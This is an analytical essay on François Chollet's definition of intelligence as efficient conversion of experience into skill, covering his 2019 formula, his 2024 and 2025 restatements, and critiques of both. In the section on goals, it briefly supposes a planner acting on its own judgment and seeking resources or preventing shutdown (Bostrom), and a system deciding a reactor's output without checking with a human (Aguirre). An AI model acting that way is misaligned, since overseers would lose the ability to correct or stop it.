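# François Chollet's definition of intelligence as the efficient use of past experience

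## What Chollet said in 2024

François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system, human or machine, turns what it already knows into the ability to handle new situations. People more often judge intelligence by performance, such as a chess rating or an exam mark. Chollet set out his definition formally in 2019 and restated it in plainer language in 2024, when large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) were passing exams written for people and researchers disagreed about what those results meant.

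Chollet is an AI researcher best known for Keras, a software library for building neural networks. He worked on it at Google for nine years, then left in 2024 to found his own company. He also created ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests for AI systems, and co-founded the ARC Prize, a competition based on them.

Chollet's fullest statement of 2024 was his August keynote in Seattle at AGI-24, a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as broadly capable as a person). The Effective Altruism Forum carries the talk as *Francois Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*. The podcast Machine Learning Street Talk released a recording of it in October and a nearly four-hour interview, *Pattern Recognition vs True Intelligence* (2024), on 6 November. He had already argued in June that people were "confusing skill and intelligence", in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Francois Chollet*.

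Chollet uses a few ordinary words in narrower senses. Skill is how well a system performs a particular task, such as driving around one town. Priors are what the system knows or assumes before it gains any experience, whether from evolution, in a person, or from engineers, in a program. Experience is the information the system takes in while learning. Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines generalization as "the ability to handle situations (or tasks) that differ from previously encountered situations". By that standard, a tic-tac-toe program that works through every possible board does not generalize, because no board it processes is new.

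A system's operational area is the range of situations in which it can act appropriately. In the keynote, Chollet used the example of driving. Someone who really knows how to drive can do it in any city, and can learn to keep left after moving from the United States to London. A self-driving car that can drive only within a mapped, geofenced district has a much smaller operational area, even if it drives smoothly there.

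### Exams, ciphers and familiarity

Chollet opened the keynote by recalling a failed forecast. In early 2023, many people expected that a model able to pass the bar exam would soon replace lawyers, and that most other desk jobs would be automated too. Chollet noted that a year and a half later, the employment rate in the United States was higher than before. That is weak evidence about intelligence, since employers can be slow to adopt even a very capable tool. He gave better evidence when he described mistakes that language models make.

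For some months after its release, ChatGPT said that ten kilos of steel and one kilo of feathers weigh the same. The usual trick question, common online, compares one kilo of each, and the model gave the answer to that version. Altered versions of the Monty Hall problem, a well-known probability puzzle about three doors, got the standard solution whether or not it still applied. Developers fixed such cases once people reported them, but Chollet said that changing the names or phrasing would often bring the failure back. So models were outscoring humans on many exams while still failing on slightly changed versions of questions they had seemed to understand.

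Chollet hypothesized that a language model's performance on a task depends entirely on how familiar the task is, not on how complex it is. The current edition of his textbook, *Deep Learning with Python* (2025), states that a model's ability to solve a problem has "nothing to do with problem complexity, and everything to do with familiarity". On this account, a model stores a vast number of small problem-solving programs during training and retrieves the one that matches the question.

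The Caesar cipher was one of his illustrations. It hides a message by shifting every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so that with a key of 3, A becomes D. Chollet said that the best models could decode messages with keys such as 3 and 5, which are common in online examples, but failed with a key such as 13. Anyone who understands the method can use any key. (Thirteen was an odd choice. A shift of 13 is the old internet convention ROT13, long popular for hiding spoilers, so it ought to be among the more familiar keys. The argument needs only that some keys are rare and that models do worse on those.)

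A harder problem for the hypothesis is deciding what counts as familiar. Outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on, so a defender can attribute any success to familiarity and any failure to novelty, and no result could disprove the claim. Testing it requires deciding beforehand which tasks are new, which is a large part of why Chollet builds tests from puzzles that neither the model nor its developers have seen.

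The claim also reflects when Chollet made it. In the keynote he allowed that language models showed a little intelligence on his benchmark, though he suspected that memorized patterns might account for it. According to the episode description for his November interview with MLST, he put their intelligence at "near-zero". In December OpenAI previewed o3, a model that spends extra computation reasoning about a problem before it answers. In a statement that Simon Willison (2024) reproduced on his weblog, Chollet credited it with "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models". In the chapter of *Deep Learning with Python* that contains the familiarity claim, he also concedes that o3 showed signs of genuine fluid intelligence, meaning the ability to work out a solution on the spot. He still makes a narrower claim there, that models lack this ability if they only apply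 what they learned in training, with no search or learning on the new problem.

### The road network and the company that builds it

Chollet resolved the puzzle by no longer treating skill as the measure of intelligence. He told the AGI-24 audience that AI research has had two different aims. He attributed the first to Marvin Minsky, who in 1968 described AI as "making machines capable of performing tasks that would require intelligence if done by humans", and the second to John McCarthy, who wanted machines to handle problems that nobody had prepared them for. Mastering a long enough list of tasks would achieve Minsky's aim, but it is little evidence of achieving McCarthy's, since the machine may have been prepared for every task on the list.

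The pairing simplifies the history. Chollet warned that McCarthy had not used those exact words, and the sentence is a paraphrase by the researcher José Hernández-Orallo, as Chollet had noted in a 2019 paper. In the same paper, he wrote that McCarthy expected generality to come from better knowledge bases, which sounds much like storing answers. In the keynote, he also linked the two aims to Darwin's view of the mind as a collection of special-purpose abilities supplied by evolution and Locke's view of it as a general capacity to learn. He put himself closer to Locke. In 2019 he had called both views probably wrong, because people learn most of what they know but start with built-in assumptions that make the learning possible. He still included those assumptions in the keynote, calling them priors, so this looks to me more like a simplification for the talk than a change of mind.

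Chollet then compared skill to a road network and intelligence to a road-building company, an analogy he has continued to use. The network takes people between places that its planners chose in advance, while the company can connect new places as the need arises. In Chollet's view, calling a finished program intelligent mistakes the product of a process for the process itself.

Treating skill as proof of general intelligence does little harm with people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it using some general ability that would also help with other things. A chess program can reach the same strength because its engineers did the thinking. In 2019 Chollet used this point to answer a familiar complaint, made by the writer Pamela McCorduck, that critics stop calling any feat "thinking" as soon as a computer manages it. He replied that the intelligence had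 been the engineers' from the start. Exams can mislead in the same way, because their designers assume that candidates haven't already seen the questions and answers, and a model trained on much of the internet may well have.

In *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* (2022), a blogger working through the 2019 paper quoted the definition and wrote, "It just doesn't really bother me how we define intelligence." He did think that AI systems need far too much training data and that people learn from much less. This difference is most of what Chollet wants the definition to pick out, and one can accept it without calling it a difference in intelligence.

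If skill and intelligence are different things, two systems with equal skill at a task should perform differently when the task changes. Chollet pointed to OpenAI Five, a program that beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after training on 45,000 years' worth of play. It could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters. Within days of the public being able to play against it, players well below champion level found strategies that beat it reliably. Human experts at the same level of skill do not usually fail in this way.

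Chollet's own reply is about how researchers use a definition. In 2019 he said that he wanted a definition people could act on, and that he wasn't claiming to have the "one true" definition. In the 2024 keynote he called the measure of intelligence a feedback signal, and said that researchers improve whatever they measure and take every shortcut the measure allows. His usual example is chess. In the 1970s the psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell promoted chess as a goal for AI because human players seem to need planning, learning and perception to play it well. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 by searching through moves. The field learned how to build a chess machine, but very little about the abilities Newell had cared about.

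I think this reply works, though Chollet sometimes concludes more from it than it supports. It gives a researcher who wants adaptable machines a good reason to measure adaptability, but it gives no such reason to a company that just wants its invoices processed. Chollet accepted this in 2019, when he called task performance a perfectly appropriate measure wherever the task is the only goal. A system whose existing skills already cover every task its users want done has little need to adapt. How many jobs are like invoice processing is an open question.

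### The wording of the definition, 2024 and 2025

Chollet named three things that a measure of intelligence should track instead of skill. The first is where a system lies between static skill, a stock of ready-made programs for known problems, and fluid intelligence, the ability to put together a new program for an unfamiliar problem. The second is the breadth of its operational area. For example, someone who can add should be able to add any two numbers, including ones far from those they practised on. The third is information efficiency, or how much data the system needed to learn the skill. All three are matters of degree, and he connected them through generalization, which he described as the relation between the information a system has (its priors and experience) and its operational area over the situations it might face in future.

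In the keynote, Chollet describes generalization as the efficient use of past experience, though summaries of the talk tend to report this as his definition of intelligence. He turns to intelligence a few sentences later, while explaining why a test has to control for priors and experience. He describes intelligence as a conversion ratio, so measuring it requires knowing the denominator.

| Date | Where | Term defined | Wording |
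|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | Chollet's paper | Intelligence, loosely | "a conversion rate" from information about some situations to good performance across as many future ones as possible |
| August 2024 | AGI-24 keynote | Generalization | "efficiency with which you operationalize past information in order to deal with the future" |
| August 2024 | The same keynote, moments later | Intelligence | "a conversion ratio" |
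| 2025 | *Deep Learning with Python*, third edition | Intelligence | "the conversion ratio between the amount of relevant information you have available" and "your future operating area" |

The idea predates 2024, but the terms for it changed. The keynote uses both "generalization" and "intelligence" for the ratio, which makes them hard to tell apart. The textbook defines generalization as the ability to deal with what is new, and intelligence as how much of that ability a system gets from a given amount of information.

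Chollet has never defined intelligence only as a ratio. *LLMs won't lead to AGI*, a forum post about the June 2024 interview, quotes him describing it as an ability to "improvise and adapt" in situations that neither evolution nor past experience prepared one for. Elsewhere in the keynote, he said that producing new abstractions (reusable patterns drawn from experience) unaided is already intelligence, and that doing so with the least possible information would be AGI. Efficiency here separates AGI from lesser intelligence, whereas under the ratio definition it is intelligence itself, so a slow learner has only a small amount.

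The textbook wording also adds two qualifications. It counts only relevant information; otherwise, every unrelated fact a person learned would increase the denominator and make them count as less intelligent. It also limits the operating area to novel situations, so a system gets no credit for handling cases its training already covered.

If two people each take twenty hours of driving lessons in the same town and only one of them can then cope in London, that person has the higher ratio, having got a larger area out of roughly the same information, assuming they started with similar priors. Putting a figure on the difference is harder, because situations don't come in countable units. Chollet said in the keynote that algorithmic information theory, the mathematics of how short a program can be and still produce a given result, could make the ratio precise. In *Deep Learning with Python*,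 he avoids the counting by recommending a practical test, which is to fix what the system knows and has experienced, then measure how it does on reference tasks known to differ enough from anything it has had access to.

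## Finding a path through future situations

Chollet also describes intelligence as pathfinding, which is what a navigation app does when it works out a route. The conversion ratio concerns how far a system gets with the information it has, and pathfinding describes how it gets there.

He explained the image in a June 2024 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*. Patel asked what use intelligence is if brute force can replace it. Chollet agreed that brute force would be enough in a world that never changed. He called intelligence "a pathfinding algorithm in future situation space" and asked Patel to picture the map in a strategy video game. "Fog of war" hides the areas the player hasn't explored, and the player knows the other areas only as they were when they were seen.

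The locations on Chollet's map are possible future situations, and the connections show which situations can lead to which. A person starts in one situation, wants to reach another, and has to work out a route from incomplete and partly outdated knowledge. According to Chollet, intelligence doesn't enable a person to find a way through an area they know nothing about or to foresee changes.

Someone with a complete map of the future could memorize the route between every pair of points. Chollet thinks many insects live roughly this way, on fixed responses that evolution built into their nervous systems. Ants, one of his textbook examples, do learn routes from landmarks, so the distinction is less sharp than he makes it. He argues that evolution couldn't prepare people with fixed responses alone, because each day differs from any that they or their ancestors have lived through.

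The image fits the ratio because, of two travellers with the same incomplete map, the better pathfinder can reach more places. In 2019 Chollet similarly wrote that higher intelligence "covers more ground" in future situation space using the same information.

### An American driver in London

In his keynote, Chollet described in one sentence the driver who learns in the United States and moves to London. Suppose she collects a hire car at Heathrow and wants to reach a friend's house across the city. Much of what she knows carries over. She can steer, brake and judge gaps in traffic, red lights still mean stop, and a child may still run after a ball that rolls into the road. But traffic now keeps left, and she sits on the right-hand side of the car.

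She can infer a lot from the rule about keeping left. Left turns are now easier than right turns, because a right turn crosses the oncoming traffic. Roundabouts must run clockwise, so she has to watch for cars coming from her right. By mirroring what she knows about driving in America, she can use one new fact to prepare for hundreds of junctions she has never seen.

The reflection also misleads her. If she relies on it, she will expect the brake and accelerator to have changed places, which they haven't. She will also expect to be allowed to turn left at a red light, because most American states allow a right turn on red, but British law forbids it. She can't work that out from anything she learned at home, so she has to read the Highway Code, ask someone, or notice that other drivers wait. Part of being a good pathfinder is recognizing when past experience can't supply a fact and stopping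 to find it out.

Chollet told Patel that a self-driving car from the San Francisco Bay Area would fail in New York or London because it needs training on each new environment, but he cited no trial. In *Deep Learning with Python* he is more favorable to Waymo's cars. He says they handle a large variety of situations because they keep a 3D model of their surroundings, with many assumptions hand-coded by engineers. Under his definition, those assumptions are priors, so a car that did well in London because of them would deserve less credit than a human learner who did equally well with fewer priors.

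### Where the map comes from

Even if nobody can find a way through completely unknown territory, people can cope with new situations because, according to Chollet, no situation is completely new. He calls this the kaleidoscope hypothesis. A kaleidoscope makes endless patterns from a few bits of coloured glass and some mirrors, and he thinks the world likewise recombines a fairly small number of "atoms of meaning". Someone from the 17th century might describe a jet plane as a big metal bird, and a shopper can find the milk in an unfamiliar supermarket because the store is laid out like others. Chollet adds that such similarities exist in nature as well as in people's minds. Animals resemble one another because they share ancestors, and electromagnetism is analogous to gravity.

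In Chollet's account, intelligence involves abstraction acquisition, which means extracting reusable elements from experience, and on-the-fly recombination, which means combining them into a model of the current situation. A person can use this model to test a route before taking it. Chollet's example is a Moon landing. A neural network that learned by trial and error might need millions of launches, whereas people can use physics to calculate a course that works within a few attempts. Most of the early American and Soviet Moon probes failed, so "a few" is an understatement, but the number was far below millions. The engineers had never been to the Moon, but they could plan the journey using laws that other people had worked out by studying other things.

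Chollet supports the kaleidoscope hypothesis with examples rather than a test. He doesn't say how many atoms there are or what finding would count against the hypothesis. People may also notice mainly the patterns they already have concepts for, in which case a much messier world could look just as orderly to them. Analogies also hold only in part. Gravity and the electric force both weaken with the square of distance, but only the electric force can also repel.

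The No Free Lunch theorem is a strong reason to accept a weaker version of the kaleidoscope hypothesis. According to the theorem, any two optimization algorithms perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem, so a learner can do better than chance only if its problems share some structure that suits it. In 2019 Chollet suggested that people may be born assuming that information in the universe has a modular, hierarchical structure. The full hypothesis amounts to the claim that this assumption is correct.

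### Two kinds of abstraction

In the textbook, Chollet describes two ways of comparing things, each producing its own kind of abstraction. Someone who finds many beetles in the garden will start to group those that look alike and form a rough picture of each type. They then need to compare a new beetle only with those few pictures. Chollet calls this value-centric abstraction. It works by degrees of similarity, underlies perception and intuition, and takes a lot of experience to become reliable.

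Program-centric abstraction depends on an exact match in structure. A programmer who notices that two pieces of code go through the same steps can write one general function to replace both, however different they look. Chollet links this kind of abstraction to reasoning and planning, and says that it can work from as few as two examples. The driver in London uses similarity to recognize an unfamiliar make of van as a van, and structure to work out which way a roundabout runs.

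Chollet writes that deep learning, the technique behind LLMs, is very good at the first kind and has "basically no ability" to produce the second. Patel challenged this with grokking, in which a neural network first memorizes its training examples and then, after much more training, learns the general rule behind them. Chollet attributed this to pressure towards the shortest program that fits the data, and agreed that it leads to generalization. Patel also mentioned Gemini 1.5, a Google model that could translate a language with fewer than 200 speakers once its prompt included a dictionary and grammar book. Chollet said he would assume the model had found a suitable template in its training data. He didn't say what the template was, which makes this reply much weaker than the one about grokking.

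He also concedes in the textbook that there is no sharp line between the two kinds, and that with enough data a neural network can learn to sort a list of five numbers. The network will still make occasional mistakes, and it needs retraining on even more data to sort ten numbers, while a few lines of ordinary code can sort a list of any length. If that is right, the two kinds differ mainly in how much experience they take. This suits a definition based on efficiency better than it suits his claim that deep learning is missing half of the mind.

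Chollet wants AI systems to combine the two, and in the keynote he illustrated this with a second pathfinding example, a metro map. Checking every possible sequence of stations would take far too long. A passenger with a map can draw a rough line from start to finish, see which metro lines it crosses, and check only those. Chollet proposes using a deep learning model to narrow the options, as the rough line does, and an exact search to check the ones that remain. Chess players do something similar when they use intuition to pick a few moves worth calculating.

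The metro journey stands for a search through possible programs, and the destination is a program that solves a particular puzzle. In the strategy game, the route is a course of action through situations that haven't happened yet. Chollet also warned that a space can be usefully mapped only if there are a great many examples to draw on and nearby points resemble each other.

### When the map is complete

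The metro passenger has a complete map but still has to plan. Chollet might not call that planning intelligent, despite what his image suggests, because he told Patel that anyone with complete information could solve the problem "with pure memory". This is true for a small map. But in chess, where the rules describe the game completely, there are far too many positions for anyone to memorize the best move in each, so players have to think.

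Chollet writes in *Deep Learning with Python* that if you have to enumerate every possible move to find the best one, "you are not very intelligent". This suggests that a player who finds the same move after considering only five is more intelligent because they use less computation, even though both players have all the relevant information. Chollet's earlier measure, from 2019, gives no credit for using less computation. It counts only information, and he listed computation, time and energy as things that others might want to add.

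Chollet cites research on the travelling salesman problem, in which people look for the shortest tour through a set of visible points. They do this almost perfectly when there are few points. When researchers asked for the longest tour instead, with all the points still visible, people did worse than a very simple rule, which is to always go next to the farthest point. Chollet's explanation is that people rely on perceptual abilities that evolved for navigation. Even excellent planning may therefore depend more on priors than on intelligence in his sense.

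Ordinary route-finding software isn't intelligent in Chollet's sense either. It applies one fixed method to any map, and by his reasoning about roads and road builders, the credit belongs to whoever invented the method. An intelligent pathfinder must also build its map and correct it along the way. Chollet's later work puts more weight on this, and *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (Chollet, 2025) called for tests of how well AI systems explore unfamiliar environments.

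### Who sets the destination

Chollet's definition of intelligence doesn't supply a goal. He told Patel that "once you set a goal," you use intelligence to work out how to reach it. In his 2019 paper, he assumed that a system is trying to produce programs that score well, and wrote that he did not attempt to model why it should. The idea of an operational area, where a system can act appropriately, also depends on a goal. For example, braking is appropriate for a driver who wants to avoid a crash, but not for a stunt driver who intends to crash.

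In 2007, the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter condensed some 70 definitions of intelligence into one, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". On its own, the pathfinding image is much like this definition. But a system that came with ready-made answers for many environments could do very well by Legg and Hutter's standard, and Chollet would rate it lower because so much of its knowledge was built in.

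Chollet also rejected their attempt to measure all intelligence on one absolute scale. He compared intelligence to physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb, but no human body is fit for the surface of Venus. He concluded that any measure must specify a range of tasks, and that for now the only workable range is tasks that matter to people. An evaluator can use that range to decide what counts as success, but it doesn't explain why a system would want to succeed.

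According to MLST's summary of his November 2024 interview, Chollet doesn't think intelligence is dangerous in itself. He regards it as a tool for turning information into useful models, and says that what matters is how people use it. Intelligence finds a path to a goal but doesn't set the goal, so on this view any harm comes from the goal that someone gives it.

In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) describe a related distinction from biology. A thermostat gets its purpose from a user or designer, whereas the parts of an organism serve to keep the organism going. They add that this test alone can't separate every organism from every possible machine. So an AI system can be a tool with no purposes of its own, but the distinction doesn't guarantee that every AI system will be one.

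The strongest objection is that a goal, even one supplied from outside, specifies an outcome but leaves out most of what its owner cares about along the way. Someone who asks for the quickest route to the airport doesn't think to add that the car shouldn't hit pedestrians. A weak planner will mostly find the usual routes, but a strong one may also find routes that nobody thought to forbid. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that many of the same intermediate steps are useful for very different goals, such as gaining resources and preventing anyone from switching the system off. A capable planner might take those steps whatever its user had asked for.

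The physicist Anthony Aguirre described a milder version on the podcast Clearer Thinking, though he wasn't replying to Chollet. He spoke as a capable system working on someone's nuclear reactor. Asking the person about every choice, such as whether the reactor should produce 10 gigawatts or 100, would be so annoying that the system would probably decide for itself. It would do so because checking with a human is slow, not because it has bad intentions. Aguirre said real control might require the person to understand what the system was doing and why, and to be able to change its goals or turn it off.

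Chollet himself warns that researchers take every shortcut a measure allows, which supports the objection. In his textbook, he calls this the "shortcut rule" and gives the example of Netflix, which in 2009 awarded $1 million to the winners of a contest for a better way to recommend films but never used their system. The winners had pursued accuracy alone and built something far too complicated to run. Chollet applies the rule to engineers, but the same reasoning applies to a machine searching for the best route to a goal.

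Chollet could reply that choosing a bad goal is a mistake in how people use the tool, which his position already allows for. That is a fair defense of the definition. But people build these systems to give them goals, and a careless goal does more damage when the system pursuing it is better at planning.

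## The formal definition of 2019 and what the restatement changes

Chollet's 2024 wording gives no way to measure information or an operational area. In his 2019 paper, he had tried to make his terms measurable. He defined intelligence there as skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks and wrote the definition as a formula.

### How a system acquires a skill

The formula describes three things that interact: a task, an intelligent system and a skill program. The task presents situations and scores the responses to them. In chess, the game is the task and each board position is a situation. The intelligent system does the learning and produces the skill program, which plays the game. The program takes in a situation and returns a response, such as a move.

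In each round of training, the task generates a situation, and the system writes a skill program without seeing it. The program responds to the situation, the task scores the response and returns some feedback, and the system updates itself before writing the next program. When training ends, the system writes one last program, which is tested on a separate series of situations in the evaluation phase. The program can keep track of what has happened so far, but the system is no longer involved.

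Skill is a property of the skill program, defined as its total score averaged over all the evaluations it might face. The evaluator decides what score counts as solving the task. In Chollet's analogy, the skill program is the road network and the intelligent system is the company that builds it.

### Counting information

Chollet measured information by algorithmic complexity, written H, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of symbols. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity, because a one-line program can print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the record can reproduce it. A skill program is also a string, so it has a complexity. H(X given Y) is the length of the shortest program that produces X with Y as its input. It is close to zero if Y contains everything needed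 to produce X, and about equal to H(X) if Y is no help.

The first quantity in the formula is generalization difficulty:

generalization difficulty = H(solution given training solution) / H(solution)

The solution is the shortest program that does well enough in evaluation. The training solution is the shortest program that would have done as well as possible in training. A result of 0 means that the training solution contains the whole solution, and a result of 1 means that it is no help. The formula gives the fraction of the solution that the training solution leaves unexplained. Chollet describes it in prose as the fraction explained, but he must have meant the unexplained fraction, since he treats a high value as a sign of a hard task.

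The shortest program that fits past data can fail on new data. This may seem odd, and *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* calls a similar remark of Chollet's "a little weird". Chollet gave an example in which a program has to label points on a line as true or false. In training, −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true, so a very short rule fits: anything above zero is true. But in evaluation, −0.1 is true, so the rule fails. A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. The example proves only that the shortest program can fail, because the short rule would have been right if −0.1 had been false.

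Chollet defined priors and experience in the same units:

priors = [H(solution) − H(solution given the system before training)] / H(solution)

experience = sum over training steps of [H(solution given the system) − H(solution given the system and the new data)] / H(solution)

Priors are the share of the solution that the system contains at the start. Experience is the sum of how much each new piece of data could help. Irrelevant data adds nothing, so the formula already limited experience to relevant information, as Chollet's later textbook wording does. Relevant data counts even if the system fails to use it, and if the system forgets something useful and sees it again, that information counts twice.

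The full formula uses a stricter version of generalization difficulty, which Chollet calls developer-aware. It measures what remains unexplained given both the training solution and the system as it was before training, so a system gets no credit for answers that its developers built in. The formula is:

intelligence = average over tasks of { task value × skill threshold × sum over curricula of [ probability of the curriculum × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience) ] }

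A curriculum is one possible course of training that gets the system to the required skill. The evaluator sets the task values. The average covers the system's scope, which is every task that has some value and that the system can learn well enough. Chollet gave a second version of the definition for the highest skill a system can reach. He wrote that, in plain English, intelligence is "the rate at which a learner turns its experience ...".

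### Two learners compared

Suppose two systems learn the same task, each has only one possible curriculum, and every weight is 1. The solution is 1,000 bits long.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Priors | 0.2 (200 bits) | 0.2 (200 bits) |
| Experience | 0.3 (300 bits) | 0.7 (700 bits) |
| Generalization difficulty | 0.6 (600 bits) | 0.2 (200 bits) |
| Score | 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2 | 0.2 / 0.9 ≈ 0.22 |

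System B's training contained more information about the solution, so B had less to work out. Both systems solved the task, so a test of skill alone would rate them equal, but A scores more than five times as high.

System A can solve the task even though its priors and experience supply only 500 bits of a 1,000-bit solution. It could have been lucky, since Chollet allows systems to act partly at random. It could also have found a program that is good enough but isn't the shortest one, which the formula measures everything against. If only one way of responding is acceptable and the system uses no randomness, its priors and experience must add up to about 1 or more. On such a task, the highest possible score is roughly the generalization difficulty, and a learner scores lower if it wastes information it received.

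### What the restatement keeps

The restatement mostly changes the emphasis, since the conversion ratio and the future situation space both come from the 2019 paper. But it is closer to the paper's prose than to its formula.

| | Formal definition, 2019 | Restatement, 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What is divided by what | Generalization difficulty by priors plus experience | Operational area by relevant past information |
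| Role of tasks | Each task gets a score, and the formula averages them | Tasks and situations together make up the area |
| Scope and value | The evaluator gives each task a value | No explicit values; the evaluator chooses reference tasks |
| Learning during the test | Learning ends before evaluation | Adapting to the new problem is essential |
| Computation | Doesn't count | Absent from the ratio, but the textbook makes economy with resources part of intelligence |

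Because the 2019 formula averages over tasks, it gives the same score to a system that can learn fifty tasks and one that can learn those and fifty more, if the efficiency is the same on each task. Under the restatement, the second system is more intelligent, provided both started with the same information, because it can handle more situations. Chollet recommended comparing systems only on tasks that both can learn, which avoids the problem but leaves the range of tasks each can learn out of the score.

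The difference over learning during the test is mostly in the wording. In *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet makes "on-the-fly adaptation" the new target for AI research. One method he describes is test-time training, in which a model adjusts some of its parameters using the examples in a test puzzle. Each ARC-AGI puzzle has a few worked examples followed by a new grid to complete. If each puzzle is a separate task, those examples are its training phase, so a system that learns from them at "test time" is doing what Chollet called training in 2019.

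### Information or computing power

Chollet later changed his position on computation, which his 2019 measure left out along with the risk involved in gathering experience. He thought that efficiency with information is often a proxy for efficiency with energy and risk. For instance, an animal that learns to avoid a predator after one encounter faces less risk than one that needs ten.

By 2025 Chollet wrote that the point of intelligence is to get results "with the least amount of resources possible". He was discussing OpenAI's o3, which at its most expensive setting used over $20,000 of computing per puzzle. He compared this to cracking a code with a supercomputer, and added that testing every possible program until one fitted the examples would, in principle, also solve the puzzles.

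The 2019 formula would give that kind of exhaustive search a score of zero if it tried the shortest programs first. The search would keep the shortest program that fitted the examples, so it could solve only tasks where that program also worked in evaluation, and Chollet counts those tasks as having no generalization difficulty. The formula doesn't penalize computation, so the search would still score zero if it took a millisecond, and a search that used just as much computation but chose its program more cleverly would lose no points for it. By the same standard, o3's bill is irrelevant, and what matters is how much it had already learned about such puzzles in training.

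Whether it matters more to use data or computing efficiently depends on which is scarce. A researcher studying a disease with twelve known patients would spend heavily on computing to learn more from each case. The maker of a phone app has plenty of examples but has to limit computing to save the battery. Chollet's 2019 measure suits the researcher better. It also has the advantage that a company can raise its score by buying more processors only if the extra computing lets the system learn more from the same data.

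López-Díaz and Gershenson add other resources to Chollet's measure. They divide the skill a system gains by the sum of the data, energy, development and time it requires, then multiply the result by a measure of how well the system keeps itself viable. To add these resources together, someone has to decide how many joules or hours count as much as one training example.

In *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, Djordjevic (2026) proposes an efficiency measure that counts energy as the only resource used. He illustrates it with three simple learners that each get eight rounds of training. In each round they see two bits, one of which determines the right action while the other is noise. The first learner learns the rule, the second memorizes all four combinations, and the third stores only the noise. The first two do equally well in training, but across 1,000 environments with varying amounts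 of noise, the rule learner always succeeds and the memorizer succeeds in 54 percent. The memorizer also uses 50 percent more energy, but this figure follows from Djordjevic's assumption that it erases memory three times per round and the rule learner twice, so the example illustrates the measure without testing it.

### Whether anyone can calculate it

Nobody can apply the 2019 formula exactly, because no general method finds the shortest program for an arbitrary string. The logician Yuri Gurevich explains in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue with a former student, that no computable function even stays within a fixed distance of H, the length of that shortest program. If one did, subtracting that distance would give a computable lower limit on H that rose without bound, and a known theorem rules this out. Any program that produces a string gives an upper limit on H for that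 string, but the formula consists of ratios and differences, so upper limits on the parts don't limit the whole.

The length of a program also depends on the language it is written in. Chollet noted that changing the language changes H by no more than a constant. Gurevich replied that the constant can be enormous and doesn't cancel out of a ratio. He imagined a task whose generalization difficulty is 1/100. In a language where every complexity is a million bits greater, the same ratio becomes 1,000,001/1,000,100, or almost 1.

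A smaller constant would still change the comparison between systems A and B. If a different language added 9,000 bits to every complexity, A would score 19.2 and B about 10.2, so A's score would be less than twice B's instead of more than five times. As the constant grows, all tasks look about equally difficult, and only priors and experience separate the systems. This would reverse the order of some other pairs.

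Gurevich's student suggests choosing one language with very little built into it and using it every time. Gurevich agrees that this would work in principle, though H would still be uncomputable. He also thinks the mathematics isn't important to Chollet's approach, since Chollet proves no theorems with it. That seems right, because the practical test Chollet recommends in his textbook doesn't require calculating H.

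### Choices the evaluator has to make

Even with a perfect way to measure complexity, two evaluators could rank the same systems differently, because each chooses their own task values and skill thresholds. Chollet accepted this in 2019 and called the task values his definition's subjective frame of reference. Evaluators can at least publish the values and thresholds they used to calculate a score.

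In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) objects that learning efficiency assumes a constant rate of learning. One student may learn quickly at first and slow down after mastering 90 percent of the material, while another starts slowly and overtakes the first near the end. Chollet's formula avoids this assumption by fixing a level of skill and counting the information each student needed to reach it. The first student might score higher at a threshold of 80 percent and the second at 99, so their ranking depends on the threshold the evaluator chooses.

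Chen also argues that children learn better than adults, so the definition implies that people become less intelligent as they grow up. Allowing for priors may not help, since adults usually start with more of them. Chollet could accept part of this argument, because psychologists find that fluid intelligence declines through adulthood while knowledge keeps growing. But fluid intelligence generally peaks in early adulthood rather than childhood. If children really do learn more from the same information across a wide range of tasks, the definition departs from the ordinary meaning of intelligence. Chen also misreads the definition as assuming unlimited data and computing. Chollet brought up unlimited data to explain how developers can give a system skill without intelligence.

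Two people could agree about everything a model can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because they define AGI differently. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) contrasts Chollet's approach with definitions based on performance. His standard compares how much data a machine and an ordinary person need to solve a new puzzle, not the best performance each can reach, so adding training data doesn't make the standard much easier to meet.

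### Systems that have stopped learning

Gurevich doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence reduces to efficient skill acquisition, though he accepts that this is one manifestation of it. When he asked the computer scientist Leslie Valiant about Chollet's definition, Valiant wanted to know what real-world phenomenon it corresponds to. One candidate is the difference between a colleague who learns a new job in a week and one who needs months. But people also call someone intelligent for what they already understand, which a measure of learning leaves out.

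Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, says a language model that reliably solves some kind of problem is still intelligent in that domain after someone fixes its parameters and removes all randomness. It can no longer learn, but it solves the problems as well as before. Ng treats Chollet's measure as a separate dimension, the ability to move from one set of tasks to another. Similarly, a trained system that isn't currently learning scores zero on Djordjevic's own efficiency measure, but he says this means "zero current acquisition efficiency, not zero intelligence".

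Chollet's formula also gives zero for any task whose solution a system already contains, because nothing remains unexplained. He accepts this implication, writing in the textbook that a trained neural network is intelligent only in the sense that a thermostat is. Ng's fixed model would be another of what Chollet calls automatons.

But the zero depends on when the evaluator starts counting. If the evaluator starts after a language model has finished training, everything the model learned counts as priors. If the evaluator starts before training and treats the training method as part of the system, the same knowledge counts as experience. The score may then be low because the model needed so much text, but it needn't be zero. The same applies to a surgeon who has removed thousands of appendixes. Learning the operation adds to her intelligence if the count starts on her first day of medical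 school, but not if it starts today.

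## What tests built on the definition have found

Evaluators don't have to agree on when to start counting experience if every system starts with the same priors and experience. The system that solves more unfamiliar tasks is then the one that converts experience into skill more efficiently. Chollet built the ARC-AGI benchmarks to approximate these conditions.

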